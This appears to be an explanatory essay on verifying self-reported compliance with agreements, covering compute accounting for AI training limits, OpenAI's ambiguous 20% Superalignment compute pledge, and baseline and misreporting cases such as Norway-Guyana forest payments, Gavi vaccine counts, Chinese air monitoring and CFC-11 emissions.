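# Agreed metrics for checking cooperation commitments when the assessed party holds the data

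## What does it mean to verify a commitment when one party holds the data?

Verification is the gathering and analysis of information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Governments developed most of the practice in arms control, where a state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rival has done the same. Countries that have agreed to cut pollution also need verification, as do donors that give aid to governments and competing companies that have promised one another some form of restraint. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists three aims: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let a party that is keeping its word show that it is.

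Many useful agreements never come about when the parties can't check whether the others are complying. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, but restraint is stable only if each can tell what the other is doing.

Verifying a commitment sometimes takes no special effort. Harack and colleagues point out that the naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no cooperative checking, because governments thought it infeasible to build a fleet in secret. But when a company runs a computation in its own data centre, outsiders may see only the building and perhaps its power lines. They depend on the company to tell them the rest.

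### One promise, from start to finish

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each promise to keep every training run below 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run is the long computation that produces a new model, and a floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the same kind of limit between states, partly because the number of operations in a run is sometimes a rough guide to the risk from the resulting model.

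The promise is the *commitment*. To check it, A and B need an *indicator*, a quantity with a unit and a method of measurement that both accept as evidence. Here the indicator is the FLOP used in each run. A's software logs how many chips each run used and for how long, and A uses the logs to prepare a *declaration*, such as a quarterly list of runs with the FLOP for each. A, the *reporting party*, carries out both steps internally. B, the *reviewing party*, then compares the declaration with whatever else it can find out, from chip purchases to interviews with A's staff. Finally, someone has to decide whether A kept its promise.

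People often call this whole process "verification", and Harack and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include reporting and monitoring. It helps to distinguish three activities. Monitoring means collecting information, through a meter, a camera or a visiting inspector. Verification in the narrower sense uses that information to test whether the declaration is true and the commitment has been kept. Judging compliance is deciding what the established facts mean under the agreement.

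Suppose B establishes that A's largest run used 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and A answers that a hardware fault forced its engineers to repeat two days of work. The parties then have to decide whether repeated work counts and whether a one per cent overshoot matters, which more measurement cannot settle. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) treated assessing compliance as part of verification, but held that the states party to a treaty are ultimately responsible for that assessment, even where an international body does the checking.

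An agreement can fail its purpose even when every step in this chain works. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### What the reporting party controls

A can shape the result at four points without writing down a single false number.

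A, the party that holds the data, decides what to record. Engineers keep logs for purposes such as billing or finding faults, not so that B can check A's commitments. If A's system deletes the records of abandoned runs, or registers one long run as five short ones, no document will later show the total.

A also chooses how to measure its computation. Suppose A used 100,000 chips for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips rarely work at full speed, so A multiplies by an estimated rate of use. At 40 per cent, the run comes to about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP and A has broken its promise, but at 35 per cent it comes to about 0.91 × 10²⁶ and A has kept it. Both rates could be reasonable estimates, and only A has the data to tell which is closer.

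A also selects which records to submit. It might give B accurate logs from the data centres where it trains models and leave out those from a data centre that, in its view, only serves customers.

Finally, A has a large say in which rooms B's inspectors enter, on which day, and whom they may question. Arms inspectors have long worked under such limits. UNIDIR describes "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, switch off certain computers and confine inspectors to designated areas. Sometimes a random draw, rather than the host, picks the areas.

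### Correct figures and complete ones

A declaration is *correct* if what it states is true. It is *complete* if it includes everything the party had to declare. If A gives an exact figure for each of nine training runs but omits a tenth run, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

Completeness is much harder to establish than correctness. B can test correctness by taking an entry from the list and checking it against the logs or the machine, but it has no list of what is missing. A single undeclared run refutes A's claim of completeness, but however many entries B confirms, there could still be another run somewhere else. Harack and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for capabilities. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, it may have to produce a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and some doubt remains even then.

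The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, ran into this problem in Iraq. For decades it had confirmed that the figures in a state's first report were right, then balanced the accounts of nuclear material site by site, tacitly assuming that the report listed everything. This method was reliable for declared material, but the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the early 1990s showed that it revealed little about anything a state had not declared.

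Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms that followed, explained in an article for the IAEA (2003) why more inspections of the same kind would not have been enough. A conclusion about completeness concerns the state as a whole, so analysts had to check whether imports, research, production figures, plant operating histories, satellite images and traces in environmental samples all fitted the programme the state had declared, and then follow up whatever did not fit.

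Hooper also held that no such exercise works without a high level of cooperation, sometimes more than the state legally owes. South Africa cooperated throughout a long and difficult review, which the agency eventually finished. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as inconsistencies came to light, and in 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether North Korea's first report had been complete.

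Even with wider access, inspectors still take much longer to rule out undeclared nuclear material than to confirm that declared material is in peaceful use. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had in force that year both a full safeguards agreement and the additional protocol that gives inspectors this access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, not because it was accusing them of anything but because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material.

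Completeness is easier to check when an activity consumes something that exists in a known and finite quantity, because every unit B can account for is unavailable for hidden use. Scher and Thiergart apply this to AI chips under the name "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the reviewing party checks the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

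In the running example, A's 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs at least 28 million chip-hours, even if every chip works at its maximum speed. Suppose B has confirmed what the chips were doing for 200 million chip-hours. The remaining 16 million could deliver at most 0.58 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so these chips cannot have completed a secret run above the limit within that quarter. B knows this without seeing what the chips did in the remaining hours. If B had confirmed only 180 million, the other 36 million would have been enough for such a run.

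The argument has weak spots. A run may stretch over two quarters, and two remainders of 16 million add up to 32 million, which is again enough. Developers can also split a run across several data centres, so the remainders at different sites add up in the same way. Above all, the calculation assumes that B knows about all of A's chips. Making sure that no chips are missing is easier than making sure that no training runs are missing, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain that governments could watch, but the problem is hardly solved. Scher and Thiergart still judge the overall task difficult. One way to check the register is to rerun some of the declared work, which would require a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

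### Three causes of a wrong report

Suppose that B finds a discrepancy: A's declaration understates a run by a fifth. The discrepancy does not reveal its own cause.

A may have lied. Harack and colleagues design their schemes against a party that will cheat whenever it can get away with it. That assumption is prudent when building a system, but it is a poor basis for judging why a particular error occurred.

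Or A may have lacked the capacity to report properly, because a logging system failed or a subsidiary kept no records. Some states have had the same problem. According to the United Nations panel, they were willing but unable to meet the UN Security Council's requirement that all countries control the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The remaining possibility is that A and B honestly disagree about what the terms mean. UNIDIR illustrates a *baseline*, the starting value against which the parties judge a change, with an agreement to reduce a force of 35,000 troops by 10 per cent a year for five years. The agreement leaves 17,500 troops if each cut is a tenth of the original force, but about 20,700 if each is a tenth of the previous year's force. Two governments could sign it in good faith and later accuse each other of miscalculating the cuts.

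Such disagreements are worse when one side applies its definitions in private. During the 1980s the United States was developing space-based missile defences while a treaty with the Soviet Union, as traditionally read, barred testing their components. A legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each planned test against internal rules and concluded that the items tested could not do a component's job, often because of design limits that outsiders might not be able to observe. The lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but no Soviet lawyer had seen the rules, which were classified, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests cleared in the same way.

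Chayes and Chayes argue that compliance problems very often do not reflect a calculated decision to violate a treaty. They also hold that the general level of compliance with treaties cannot be established empirically, so their view is better read as a sensible starting assumption than as a measured frequency. It does not fit the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a treaty on air pollution. The protocol had clear language and gave its parties adequate time, and states with greater political capacity complied no better than others.

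The cause of a failure matters because the remedies differ. The UN panel recommends advice and help with capacity for inadvertent failures, and stronger measures for deliberate ones that threaten other parties. Treating every error as fraud also gives honest reporters a reason to volunteer less information.

### Why the reporting party keeps its files closed

A has legitimate reasons not to hand over all its raw data, even though that would be the obvious remedy. Besides a FLOP count, its training logs can reveal to B, a competitor, the design of the model, the make-up of its training data and methods that took years to develop. The same data centre may also process customers' private information, which A has no right to share.

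The stakes are higher for states, because an inspector who counts weapons at a military base also learns about the base's defences. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main impediment to arms control, because monitoring must reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others of its compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence analysis, applies this concern to AI. It adds that some arms treaties depended on rivals accepting that they were roughly equal and mutually vulnerable, and that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

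According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant material a check exposes, and what the other side can already find out. Well-designed checks can reduce the exposure. Under the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could X-ray a canister to learn which type of missile was inside, at a resolution too coarse to show its design secrets.

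A refusal to grant access proves little, because honest parties also have reasons to refuse. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he worried that they would expose the apparatus protecting his regime, and that foreign powers could use this information to attack the regime. From outside, that looks much like hiding weapons. Complete openness would not settle everything either, because even if A gave B every file it had, B would have only the records that A had chosen to make.

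So the parties rely on partial remedies. They can choose indicators that A cannot easily improve except by doing what it promised. B can examine a sample of records or sites that A could not predict, choosing the number according to the odds of catching a violation. B can also measure independently, using satellite pictures, electricity consumption or chip sales, without A's data or help. The parties can collect data jointly, with both controlling the measuring procedure so that neither can alter the result alone. An auditor accepted by both can read the confidential records and report only the conclusions. Technical proofs, many of them cryptographic, may allow A to show that a statement about its computations is true without revealing the underlying data.

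## How is a promise turned into a measure that both sides accept?

A and B's promise was easier to turn into an indicator because it already contained a number and a unit. Many promises are vaguer, such as "we will devote a fair share of our computing power to safety". For a promise like that, the parties have to agree on several details before anyone collects data.

### What the definition has to fix

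The parties first need a unit of measurement. Developers use several kinds of chip, and a new one can do many times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a plain count of chip-hours is misleading. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose converting everything into hours on one reference chip, such as Nvidia's H100. Companies would also publish their conversion ratios, because a company that sets its own ratios in private can change the result.

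The parties can define both the numerator and the denominator of a share in several ways. Dean and Larsen give the example of a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for research to make its models more capable and 4 per cent for other research. Another 4 per cent runs classifiers that screen for misuse, 21 per cent serves customers and 7 per cent sits idle. From the same logs, the parties could calculate a safety share of 4 per cent by dividing the other research by all compute, nearly 6 per cent by dividing it by research compute alone, or 8 per cent by adding the classifiers to the other research and dividing by all compute.

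Published figures are easy to misread. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic proposed compute allocation as one of three public measures of the pace of AI development, and released a snapshot of its own. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work, rising to 12 per cent for research that AI carried out itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gave the same range as a share of the company's "computing resources" and described the work as safety monitoring, which changes both the numerator and the denominator. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work, so counting some of that compute as safety work would have raised the safety share.

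The parties need a *threshold*, the value that separates keeping the promise from breaking it, and a *date* or period to which it applies. A yearly average lets a company do nothing until December. A sample week is reliable only if the method of picking the week is sound. If the promise is to change something, the parties also need a *baseline*, the starting value from which they measure the change.

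The two sides then have to agree on how to measure and who does the measuring. In Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs every job with details such as its owner, chip type and running time, and people and AI models sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks, say, the company publishes the totals and describes perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

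The *permitted error* matters in close cases. If the threshold is 20 per cent and the auditor finds 19.6, give or take 1, it is unclear whether the company has passed, and the parties will argue unless they have agreed beforehand how to treat such a result. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, the error would exceed the entire share used for non-capability research in their own example.

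Finally, the parties need a rule for changing the definition, because chips and research methods change within a few years. They can require both sides' consent and have the company report figures under both the old and new definitions for a while, so that nobody mistakes the effect of a new definition for progress. This rule is much easier to write at the start than during a dispute.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent

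In July 2023 the AI developer OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". But Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the compute in the fourth.

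The table shows how far apart these readings would be if the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year and the company's total compute then doubled every year, reaching 800 units in the fourth. It also includes a reading that many outsiders adopted, a fifth of whatever compute OpenAI has at the time.

| Reading of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
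| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Little at first, the bulk at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of the current amount each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest obligation is fifteen times the smallest. Under the first reading, the fourth year's 5 units would be about 0.6 per cent of the company's compute. The words "secured to date" rule out only the last row. They also leave open whether "secured" covers only the chips OpenAI was already running or also those it had on order.

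In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20 per cent, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. That July, five US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what the percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The senators left out OpenAI's phrase "secured to date", so they were asking about a larger promise than OpenAI had made.

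OpenAI replied that it was upholding the pledge, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described as 20 per cent for safety-related research over multiple years. The reply gave no figure for the compute already used. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the 20 per cent was for "safety efforts across the entire company". The original announcement partly supports this reading, because it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and presented the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models, so counting all "safety efforts" towards the 20 per cent uses a much wider numerator than the one announced.

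In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring required about 20 per cent extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring counts as a safety effort and OpenAI ran it on everything, the company could come close to its target without doing any alignment research. It would fall slightly short, because an extra 20 units on top of 100 are only a sixth of the total.

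Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and were well placed to know the team's budget, though less so to know what other teams spent. The four years also run until July 2027, and on the back-loaded reading most of the compute would not be due until the last year. So there is good evidence that the Superalignment team did not get the compute it expected, but outsiders cannot establish whether OpenAI has broken its promise.

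A version that somebody could check might look like this:

| To be fixed | 2023 announcement | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Compute" | Hours on one reference chip, with public conversion ratios |
| Numerator | Work on superintelligence alignment | Hours used by listed research projects on controlling systems smarter than people, without product monitoring or mixed-purpose work |
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date" | Hours that all chips running or on firm order on 5 July 2023 could supply in one year |
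| Baseline | None | Hours spent on the same kind of work in the previous year; only hours above that level count |
| Threshold | 20% | 20% of the denominator in total, with at least 4% in every year |
| Date | "Over the next four years" | Yearly reports, the last for the year ending 5 July 2027 |
| Procedure | None | Job logs, sorted by written rules, with a random sample of projects |
| Who measures | Not stated | OpenAI keeps the logs and an outside auditor recalculates the share |
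| Permitted error | None | One percentage point; a result within the margin leads to a larger sample |
| Rule for changes | None | Company and auditor both consent; old and new figures appear together for a year |

This version sets the smallest obligation that the promise's wording allows, and a stricter one would change only the threshold. The yearly minimum prevents OpenAI from leaving nearly everything to the end, which may matter a good deal. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take extra safety compute either from its customers or from capability research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers and spending it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, within one percentage point of the best rule that Gan tested. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not a forecast. The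 table does not specify where the compute must come from. In the model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, whereas taking it from customers does not change when those capabilities arrive.

However OpenAI had worded its promise, no one would have been in a position to review it, because the promise was made to the public at large. No outside party had agreed with OpenAI on what the promise meant or had a right to see the figures.

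### Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

A compute share measures an *input*, the resources that go into the work. The parties can also measure a *process* (whether the company followed certain steps), an *output* (what the work directly produced) or an *outcome* (whether the promise achieved its purpose). For safety research, the four measures might be chip-hours, whether a safety review took place before each large training run, the number of tests completed, and the drop in dangerous failures once people use the model.

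Inputs are usually the easiest to check. Computation leaves logs, electricity bills and purchase records, which should be consistent with one another. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that before a training run, developers declare its duration, expected compute and dataset, and the expected capability of the model. These should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch would prompt questions. But inputs can reveal little about whether a commitment is serving its purpose, since a company could spend its whole 20 per cent on experiments that teach it nothing. Compute is an imperfect guide even to capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that some training techniques, above all those that teach a model to reason, turn compute into capability at a different rate from others.

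An auditor can confirm from documents that a process such as a review took place, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone took it seriously. Outputs are easy to count but hard to interpret. OpenAI (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but cautions that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly hold up progress. A count of experiments misses those tasks. Pretraining loss, which some developers favour as a common measure of capability, is also an output. Any of these measures gives a company an incentive to game it by producing more of whatever is counted.

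Outcomes come closest to measuring what a promise is meant to achieve, but they often appear late and have many causes. If no AI system causes a disaster in 2027, that is little evidence that A did enough safety research in 2026. Some outcomes, though, are easier to observe than the work behind them. A satellite can photograph a cleared forest even if a foreign government may struggle to find out what a ministry spent on forest rangers.

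### The Paris Declaration

In 2005 donor and recipient governments met in Paris to agree on how to make aid work better. Recipients were dealing with dozens of donors who ran separate projects, sent separate missions and paid at unpredictable times. In the resulting Paris Declaration, both sides accepted 12 indicators and agreed to set targets for 2010. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps the official text.

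Most of the indicators concern process. The *Paris declaration on aid effectiveness* (2022), a summary from donors in Tanzania, includes indicators of whether donors release aid on schedule, let recipients spend it on suppliers from other countries, and carry out field missions jointly with recipients. Recipients also had obligations, such as setting up transparent frameworks for measuring results.

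The twelfth indicator covers mutual accountability, the idea that donors and recipients answer to each other. It measures whether a country regularly reviews how both sides are implementing their commitments. The target was for every recipient country to hold such reviews, but a country could meet this standard even if its reviews changed nothing. In a study for the United Nations' forum on development cooperation, Matthew Martin found much confusion about what mutual accountability meant and how to measure it.

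Surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2011 tracked the indicators. In each country, a coordinator from the recipient government collected answers from ministries and donors, while World Bank staff scored some of the indicators on the quality of the government's own systems. To measure whether aid arrived on schedule, the surveys compared what donors said they had planned to pay with what the government had recorded as received. Neither side could determine that result alone, but a low score might mean that donors paid late or that the ministry kept poor records. Participation was voluntary, and 78 countries and territories took part in the last round, according to Research and Markets' *Aid Effectiveness 2011*, so the global figures cover only those willing to be examined.

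Some indicators had two parts, so the final survey counted 13 targets. The parties had met one, on how far donors coordinated their technical assistance. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, described this as donors keeping their promise to talk more to each other. The target was not demanding, because it required half of such assistance to go through coordinated programmes, and the first survey had already put the share at just under half.

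The parties made considerable progress towards many of the other 12 targets. OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2011* (2011) also found that recipient governments seemed to have gone further than donors in keeping their promises. Among the donors, Social Watch's *Aid effectiveness targets have been missed* reports that Denmark met seven of its targets, Ireland six and the United States one.

This worked tolerably well as measurement. The parties had fixed the indicators and targets in advance, and the survey organisers published a result that embarrassed their own members. But the headline targets were global averages, so a donor that did badly could blame the others. Martin recommended that each recipient country set yearly targets for individual donors, so that each missed target could be traced to a particular donor.

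### Why each side prefers its own measure

Parties know roughly how they will score on an indicator before they agree to it, so they bargain for one that favours them. Suppose company X has 1,000 units of compute and uses 700 for research, including 42 for safety. Its rival Y has 200 units and uses 80 for research, including 12 for safety. X would prefer to compare absolute amounts, where it leads by 42 units to 12, while Y would prefer to compare shares of research compute, where it leads by 15 per cent to 6 per cent. If safety is measured as a share of all compute, Y's lead narrows to 6 per cent against 4.2 per cent.

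All three measures are defensible, so the companies can disagree in good faith about which to use. An absolute amount makes sense if the parties care about how much safety research gets done, while a share makes sense if they care about how a company balances caution against speed. Agreeing on the purpose first can therefore help them choose. Otherwise they may adopt several indicators with a threshold for each, though this makes it more likely that each company will meet some thresholds and miss others.

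Setting an easy threshold is another way to secure a good score. The technical assistance target had this effect, whether or not any donor intended it. When all the parties prefer a lenient threshold, none of them has a reason to object.

### Norway, Guyana and the price of a baseline

In November 2009 Norway promised Guyana up to US$250 million by 2015 if Guyana kept its rainforest largely intact. Guyana did not yet have a full system for measuring the carbon in its forest, so the two governments agreed on interim indicators. The main one was the yearly deforestation rate, which Guyana's forestry commission measured from satellite images. Others tracked damage short of clearing, using measures such as the volume of timber logged and the loss of large intact areas. An outside firm, Det Norske Veritas, verified the early reports.

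Norway's payments depended on the gap between the measured rate and the agreement's baseline, called the *reference level*. The formula converted this gap from hectares into tonnes of carbon dioxide and valued each tonne at US$5.

Guyana had been losing only about 0.03 per cent of its forest a year and could hardly go much lower. Its historical rate was the obvious baseline but would have earned it next to nothing, while a country that had been felling fast could earn a lot by slowing down. Guyana's government had argued for a much higher figure. It drew on work by the consultancy McKinsey to claim in its development strategy that economically rational land use would clear about 4.3 per cent a year. The two governments settled on 0.275 per cent, midway between Guyana's historical rate and an average of 0.52 per cent for developing countries.

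In Guyana's forest of roughly 18 million hectares, the formula's baseline of 0.275 per cent is 49,500 hectares a year, while the historical rate is about 5,400. If Guyana cleared 10,000 hectares in a year, nearly twice as much as before, the formula would credit it with saving 39,500. Critics objected that Norway would be paying for a rise in deforestation. The agreement later included a second limit, which reduced payments once the rate passed 0.056 per cent and ended them at 0.1 per cent. In 2012 mining, mostly for gold, pushed the rate to about 0.08 per cent, high enough to reduce the payment.

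The payments appear to have reduced tree cover loss in Guyana, even though the baseline was generous. In a 2019 evaluation, Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt compared Guyana with other countries whose tree cover had followed a similar path before the agreement. They estimated that Guyana lost 35 per cent less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the programme. At a deforestation rate of 0.056 per cent, the payment formula implied a reduction of 80 per cent. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap suggests that the baseline greatly overstated the programme's effect.

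### When the reporting party supplies the baseline

A baseline such as Guyana's 4.3 per cent describes what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. Even when the baseline is a historical fact, the reporting party may be the only one with the records. It can then appear to keep its promise by overstating the baseline.

Suppose A promises to cut the compute it uses for capability research by 20 per cent. It uses 100 units but declares 125, perhaps by including idle chips. A cut of 20 per cent from 125 leaves 100, so A can go on as before. Every later measurement may be accurate, and an auditor who checks only those will find nothing wrong.

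A can raise the starting figure without misreporting, by proposing its busiest quarter as the starting point or by expanding its research while the talks are still going on. The incentive reverses when the promise is to spend a share of the starting amount. OpenAI, for example, owes less if its figure for the compute it had secured by July 2023 is lower.

B can defend itself by insisting on a starting period that ended before anyone proposed an agreement, and by comparing A's figure with chip purchases and electricity use from that time. An outsider can also calculate the baseline, as the evaluators of the Guyana programme did, though only years after Norway had begun to pay. Or the parties can drop the baseline and set an absolute limit, such as the 10²⁶ FLOP in A and B's original promise. That favours whichever company is already below the limit, so the two are likely to bargain over the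 number instead.

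## How do reported figures come to misstate compliance?

An inflated baseline is only one way a report can mislead. Learning how reports mislead in practice requires cases where someone later measured the same thing without relying on the reporting party. These cases are fairly rare because a second measurement costs money and the reporting party seldom has a reason to ask for one.

### Gavi's reward for each vaccinated child

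In 2000, Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments US$20 for each additional child who got all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments held the data, and Gavi based its payments on the official counts they submitted.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared those counts with household surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes and check children's vaccination cards or ask the parents. Up to 2006, the 51 governments that received payments had reported 13.9 million additional children immunised. The surveys implied 7.4 million (range 5.7 to 9.2 million). At US$20 a child, Gavi should have paid about US$150 million on the survey estimate, but it had paid US$290 million.

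According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, six countries overstated their increase fourfold, ten by more than double and 23 by less than that, while eight understated it.

Gavi disputed the size of the gap. Its *Immunisation services support ISS update* put the possible overpayment at US$30 million to US$40 million across eight countries. Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had mixed start-up grants with rewards and included two countries that never received a reward. These are fair points, but Gavi was defending its own programme. Its benchmark was also less independent, because the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates it used draw partly on the same official reports.

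Household surveys can be used to check official figures, but they have errors of their own and are sometimes less accurate. *Reply to comments on Monitoring vaccination coverage* lists two surveys of Pakistani children for 2012 that put coverage at 65 and 81 per cent. People may also claim vaccinations they never had. Collins (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared surveys from 14 countries with official vaccination records and found that the surveys typically gave much higher figures.

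It is hard to say why the official counts were too high. Stephen Lim and colleagues found that the gap between reports and surveys widened significantly in countries that received the reward, after allowing for differences between countries and years. But in the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), Lim mentioned causes other than fraud, such as incomplete records in health centres and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

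If payments were the whole explanation, governments should have exaggerated coverage more for the rewarded vaccine than for others. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, tested this with 71 surveys covering children from 2009 to 2013. Official coverage typically exceeded survey coverage by 27 percentage points for the rewarded vaccine and by 26 to 30 points for the others. This weakens the incentive explanation but does not refute it. An outdated estimate of the number of infants would produce this pattern, because it inflates coverage for every vaccine alike, but so would a clinic that overstated all its tallies. The gaps are probably too large, since Dolan and MacNeil counted a child as vaccinated only if a card confirmed it, and many families had no card to show. Their data also start three years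 after those of Lim and colleagues end.

Gavi suspended the payments and asked an independent team to review the data. The team concluded that no single measure was good enough to be a gold standard, according to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS*. It recommended calculating rewards from the combined estimates of the World Health Organization and UNICEF, and basing them partly on the proportion of children vaccinated. Gavi then resumed payments to all but seven countries.

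A government can exaggerate real progress, and many of the additional children reported as vaccinated did receive the vaccine. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses only household surveys and estimates that Gavi's support raised coverage with this vaccine by about 8 percentage points, with a range of 2 to 14.

### Chinese air pollution before and after automatic monitors

China's central government gave cities targets for cleaner air, and for years the cities reported their own results. They counted "Blue Sky Days", when a pollution index stayed below a cutoff. ABFER's *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), slides from a seminar on the economics of pollution control, notes that the index fell just under the cutoff on suspiciously many days. From 2013 the government built about 1,500 automatic stations, which made it much harder for local officials to alter the readings.

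Cities switched to automated monitoring on different dates. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to ten micrometres across, just before and just after each city's switch. Changing a monitor does not make the air dirtier, and pollution is very unlikely to rise by coincidence on each city's switch date. A jump in the reported figures therefore points to a change in the reporting.

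Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings are right, the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the PM10.

The estimated change varies a good deal from city to city around the average. The American Economic Association's city-level results show an estimated increase in more than 70 per cent of cities, and in 33 of them it was large enough to rule out chance. Random noise alone would produce an increase in about half the cities. Manipulation therefore looks widespread, but it is impossible to tell from the data whether any particular city with a small increase was cheating.

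New instruments might also give higher readings for technical reasons. Greenstone and colleagues found larger under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Officials in dirtier cities had more to hide, which supports the explanation that they manipulated the data, but poorer cities may have had worse equipment before the new instruments were installed.

Automation may not permanently fix the problem either. Research discussed in the ABFER slides found that, after a later reform, new collusive ties with the monitors formed through procurement, and under-reporting followed.

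### CFC-11 under the Montreal Protocol

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production of such gases by 2010. Each government reports its own country's production to the treaty's secretariat. Reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reports the second measurement, which used air samples from remote sites around the world. At about 230 parts per trillion, the atmosphere holds roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 of this each year, or 92,000 tonnes. Between 2015 and 2017, the concentration fell by only 1 part per trillion a year, or about 23,000 tonnes, so emissions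 must have been adding about 69,000 tonnes a year.

The researchers' own model put emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016. That was 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000) above the average for 2002 to 2012, although emissions should have been falling.

The treaty limits production, but the researchers had measured emissions, so they had to rule out innocent explanations. Old foam still leaks CFC-11, but to explain the increase it would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. A change in high-altitude winds could have slowed the gas's destruction, and the researchers conceded that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. CFC-11 had also begun to arrive at an observatory in Hawaii together with industrial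 chemicals from eastern Asia.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then narrowed down the location of the emissions using measurements from South Korea and Japan. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) later attributed 60 ± 40 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. The origin of the rest is unknown because few regions have downwind stations that could locate a source.

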